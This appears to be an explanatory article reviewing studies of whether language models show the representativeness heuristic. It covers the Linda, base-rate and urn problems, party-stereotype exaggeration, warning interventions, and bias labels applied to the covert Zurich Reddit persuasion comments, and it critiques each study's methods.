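| Problem | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Llama 3 70B (2024) |
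|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Engineers and lawyers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two hospitals | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Average heights at two post offices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two urns | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Smaller and older models did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually solved all ten problems about beliefs, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

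A model that scored 100% on a problem answered it correctly every time, but could still fail other problems of the same kind. GPT-4 always solved the hospital problem but never the one about urns, although both depend on sample size. One urn holds 10 beads and the other 100, with the same proportions of red and green. A person draws 9 beads from the small urn or 15 from the large one, putting each bead back before the next draw, and then guesses the majority colour. The large urn is better because only the number of draws matters, though the small one is tempting because nine draws seem to cover most of its beads. If 60% of the beads are red, most of the draws will be red 79% of the time with 15 draws and 73% of the time with 9.

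The test with engineers and lawyers was also easier than the original because Bini and colleagues put the versions with 70 and 30 engineers in the same prompt, which draws attention to the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky had shown each version to a different group.

### Answering from memory

Many textbooks, articles and websites include the Linda problem, usually with the answer. A model can therefore get it right by reproducing the answer, without applying the conjunction rule. Changing the problem is one way to check whether the model applies the rule.

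*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds a sentence to the sketch stating that Linda is active in the feminist movement. The question is then whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement, which the added sentence already answers. The paper includes the response of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, among its examples of "context corruption", where material from the original puzzle gets into the answer to the altered one. This single response doesn't show how often that happens.

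Particular words may trigger the error. Jhang cites a 2024 study by Chadimová and colleagues in which models broke the conjunction rule less often when meaningless codes replaced the suggestive words in a modified Linda problem.

Jhang tested five models in October and November 2026, using new problems instead of the famous ones. The base-rate problems used 20 scenarios. In one version, a test detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so the probability that a flagged case is true is 8% when the base rate is 1%, 50% when it is 10%, and 79% when it is 30%. Comparing a model's answers at the three base rates gives the weight it places on the base rate, like the weight *w* calculated earlier for the engineers and lawyers. The weight was close to 1, the correct value, for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B.

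These problems supplied every number in a clear format and contained no stereotypes, so they mainly tested calculation. Small models did much worse when Jhang put the numbers into short stories. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-8B (2025) was off by an average of 30 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini (2024) by 11. Each figure comes from only four problems.

To test the conjunction rule, Jhang wrote 20 new character sketches. One describes Tomasz, who hikes nearly every weekend with a camera and a field guide and lists every bird species he sees. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club.

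The models gave probabilities for each conjunction and its parts, either in separate requests or all in one. The separate requests resemble the experiments in which one group of people judges "bank teller" and another judges "feminist bank teller". Jhang subtracted the probability of the less likely part, such as driving a truck, from the probability of the conjunction. A positive difference breaks the conjunction rule.

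Separate requests raised this difference by an average of 2.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 3.3 to 3.4 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All these effects were smaller than the five points that Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Even in separate requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash with more reasoning, gave the conjunction a lower average probability than its less likely part, as they should.

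An average can hide errors about particular people. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues that counted errors instead of averaging. In that study, GPT-5 (2025) broke the conjunction rule in 18.8% of judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

### Do the problems test what their labels say?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, place the Linda problem in a category called "Base-rate & Probabilistic Reasoning", along with the engineers and lawyers problem. The Linda problem gives no base rates, and the correct ranking does not depend on them. Claude 3 Opus always solved the Linda problem and never solved the engineers and lawyers problem, so a combined score would not show which problem it failed.

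A sample problem from the same study has a more serious weakness. The model estimates the chance that a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. A second version adds that another company recently launched a similar line and increased its market share by 25%. The researchers count a change of more than ten percentage points between the two estimates as bias. But the success of a similar product is relevant evidence, so a sensible forecaster might well raise the estimate.

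Huang and colleagues report, as one of their main findings, that instructions meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on judgement problems by 4.4% in three models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B). But they counted an answer as accurate if it matched the one the model gave without the extra information, so some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable uses of evidence.

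### Exaggerating the positions of political parties

Representativeness may also affect how language models describe groups. The stereotype model of Bordalo and colleagues predicts that people exaggerate the traits that distinguish one group from another. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, looked for the same exaggeration in six language models from 2023 and 2024. They asked the models to place the Republican and Democratic parties on scales from a long-running American election survey, and compared the answers with where Republicans and Democrats had placed themselves.

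On health insurance, 1 means a government plan and 7 means private insurance. Republicans averaged 4.9 and Democrats 3.1, but GPT-3.5 gave the Republican Party an average of 6.9. The researchers measured the exaggeration with a number γ:

predicted Republican average = true Republican average + γ × (true Republican average − true Democratic average)

6.9 = 4.9 + γ × (4.9 − 3.1)

This gives a γ of 1.11, so GPT-3.5's error was slightly larger than the difference between the parties. Survey respondents' guesses of the Republican Party's position averaged 5.1, which gives a γ of 0.13.

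Over ten questions, γ averaged 0.44 for people, while the models' averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. These averages depend heavily on questions where the parties hardly differ, because γ is the error divided by the difference between the parties. On women's rights, the parties were only about 0.3 points apart, so people's guesses for Republicans, which were 0.9 points too high, gave a γ of 3.26. GPT-3.5's γ for health insurance was about a third of that, although its error was more than twice as large.

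The survey averages may not be the right standard either. The survey data run from 1948 to 2020, and the health insurance figures include more than 29,000 people, so those figures must combine many years. If the parties have since moved apart, a model that describes their recent positions will seem to exaggerate. A party's official position may also be more extreme than the views of its average supporter. The comparison with human guesses partly accounts for this second problem, since people and models both placed the party itself.

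A positive γ shows that a model shifted its estimate for Republicans away from the Democrats, but not that representative traits caused the shift. Jeoung and colleagues also divided each error by a measure of how representative the party's most distinctive answers were. The result adds little evidence, because it is positive for Republicans whenever the model overestimates their average.

Comparing two questions is more informative. On the scale from liberal to conservative, the answer most representative of Republicans, 6, was also their most common answer. On defence spending, their most representative answer was 6, but their most common was 4. If models overweight representative answers, they should exaggerate more on defence. GPT-4's estimate for Republicans was too high by 0.89 points on the first question and 1.36 on the second, while GPT-3.5's was too high by 0.89 and 2.01. This fits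 the stereotype model, though two questions can differ in many other ways.

### Warning the model

Jeoung and colleagues then tried to reduce the exaggeration by warning the models about the heuristic, asking them for reasons, or explaining the heuristic after a first answer and asking for a revision. They measured the effect with another number, κ, based on the answer that most distinguishes Republicans from Democrats in the model's output. To calculate κ, they divided that answer's frequency in the output for Republicans by its frequency for Democrats, then divided the result by the answer's true share among Republicans.

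| Average κ on the election survey | No intervention | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

The large reductions in κ for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 do not by themselves show that the models' averages moved closer to the survey average, because κ does not measure that distance. κ also depends on the number of answers collected, because the researchers added one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. If a model gives an answer all 20 times for Republicans and never for Democrats, the ratio is 21 to 1. With only five repetitions, the same all-or-nothing pattern would give a ratio of 6 to 1.

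On four of the ten questions, GPT-4's κ fell by this same factor of 3.5 after the warning; for health insurance, it fell from 112.3 to 32.1. The reduction could therefore come from collecting fewer answers rather than less stereotyping. A better test would compare the averages before and after the warning, using the same number of answers.

### Arguments from resemblance

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all from 2024. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of these comments for signs of cognitive biases.

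Their rule for representativeness covered arguments that "inferred probability from narrative coherence, stereotype fit, or descriptive resemblance". Comments that only described or criticised such reasoning in others did not count. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, applied the labels and could give a comment more than one.

| Label | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 671 | 43.8% |
| Representativeness | 620 | 40.5% |
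| Attribute substitution | 619 | 40.4% |
| Law of small numbers | 313 | 20.4% |
| Base-rate neglect | 22 | 1.4% |

The label for base-rate neglect applied only when there was a base rate in the context, and online arguments seldom provide one. The low figure for this label therefore does not mean that the comments used base rates well.

Two human raters checked 400 of the labels, 50 for each of eight biases, and agreed with nearly all of the 50 for representativeness. But the researchers had already used the same 400 cases to improve their instructions, so the labels are probably less accurate on other cases.

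One published example also seems to fall outside the rule. A commenter defending the term "First Nations" argues that all nations change, and that modern France is still legitimate although it differs from Gaul. The model labelled the comment as using representativeness, but the quoted passages contain only comparisons between nations and no judgment of probability.

Jaidka and Ahmed did not apply the bias labels to comments by people on the same forum, so the 40.5% cannot show whether the models argued from resemblance more often than people do. The models' comments were also selected, since the Zurich system generated sixteen replies to each post and used a language model to choose the best.

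### What a human-like error shows

A model's persuasive comment is especially weak evidence of how the model judges probability, because the comment's purpose is to win an argument. A lawyer can appeal to a stereotype without believing it, and a model can write such an argument but still give a sensible probability when asked for one.

Wrong answers to probability questions are more direct evidence, but they can also have several causes. Kahneman and Tversky linked people's errors to representativeness by asking one group to judge resemblance and another to judge probability. Neither Jhang nor Bini and colleagues asked the models to judge resemblance separately. A model could reproduce an error common in its training text, or miscalculate, without using resemblance in place of probability.

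"Digital twins" are models set up to answer as particular people would. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares six models from 2025 and 2026 with the people they were supposed to imitate. On the Linda problem, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same item was between −0.03 and 0.03. Across the items within each person's set of answers, the correlation was between 0.47 and 0.81. The twins largely reproduced the usual order of the answers, but gave almost no information about which people would answer differently.

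Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity more directly than a person's. Huang and colleagues recorded this activity in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B as the models processed pairs of prompts. For judgement problems, one prompt stated that similar past cases are a reliable guide to the future, and the other stated that they are not. Across four families of bias, a simple classifier told the two kinds of prompt apart with an average accuracy of 97.8%. The classifier may have detected the different instructions rather than a bias in the models' reasoning.

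They then altered the internal activity along the direction that separated the two kinds of prompt, which reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. This is better evidence that the direction affects the answers. But for judgement biases, the change also lowered Qwen's scores on tests of other abilities by up to 19 percentage points.
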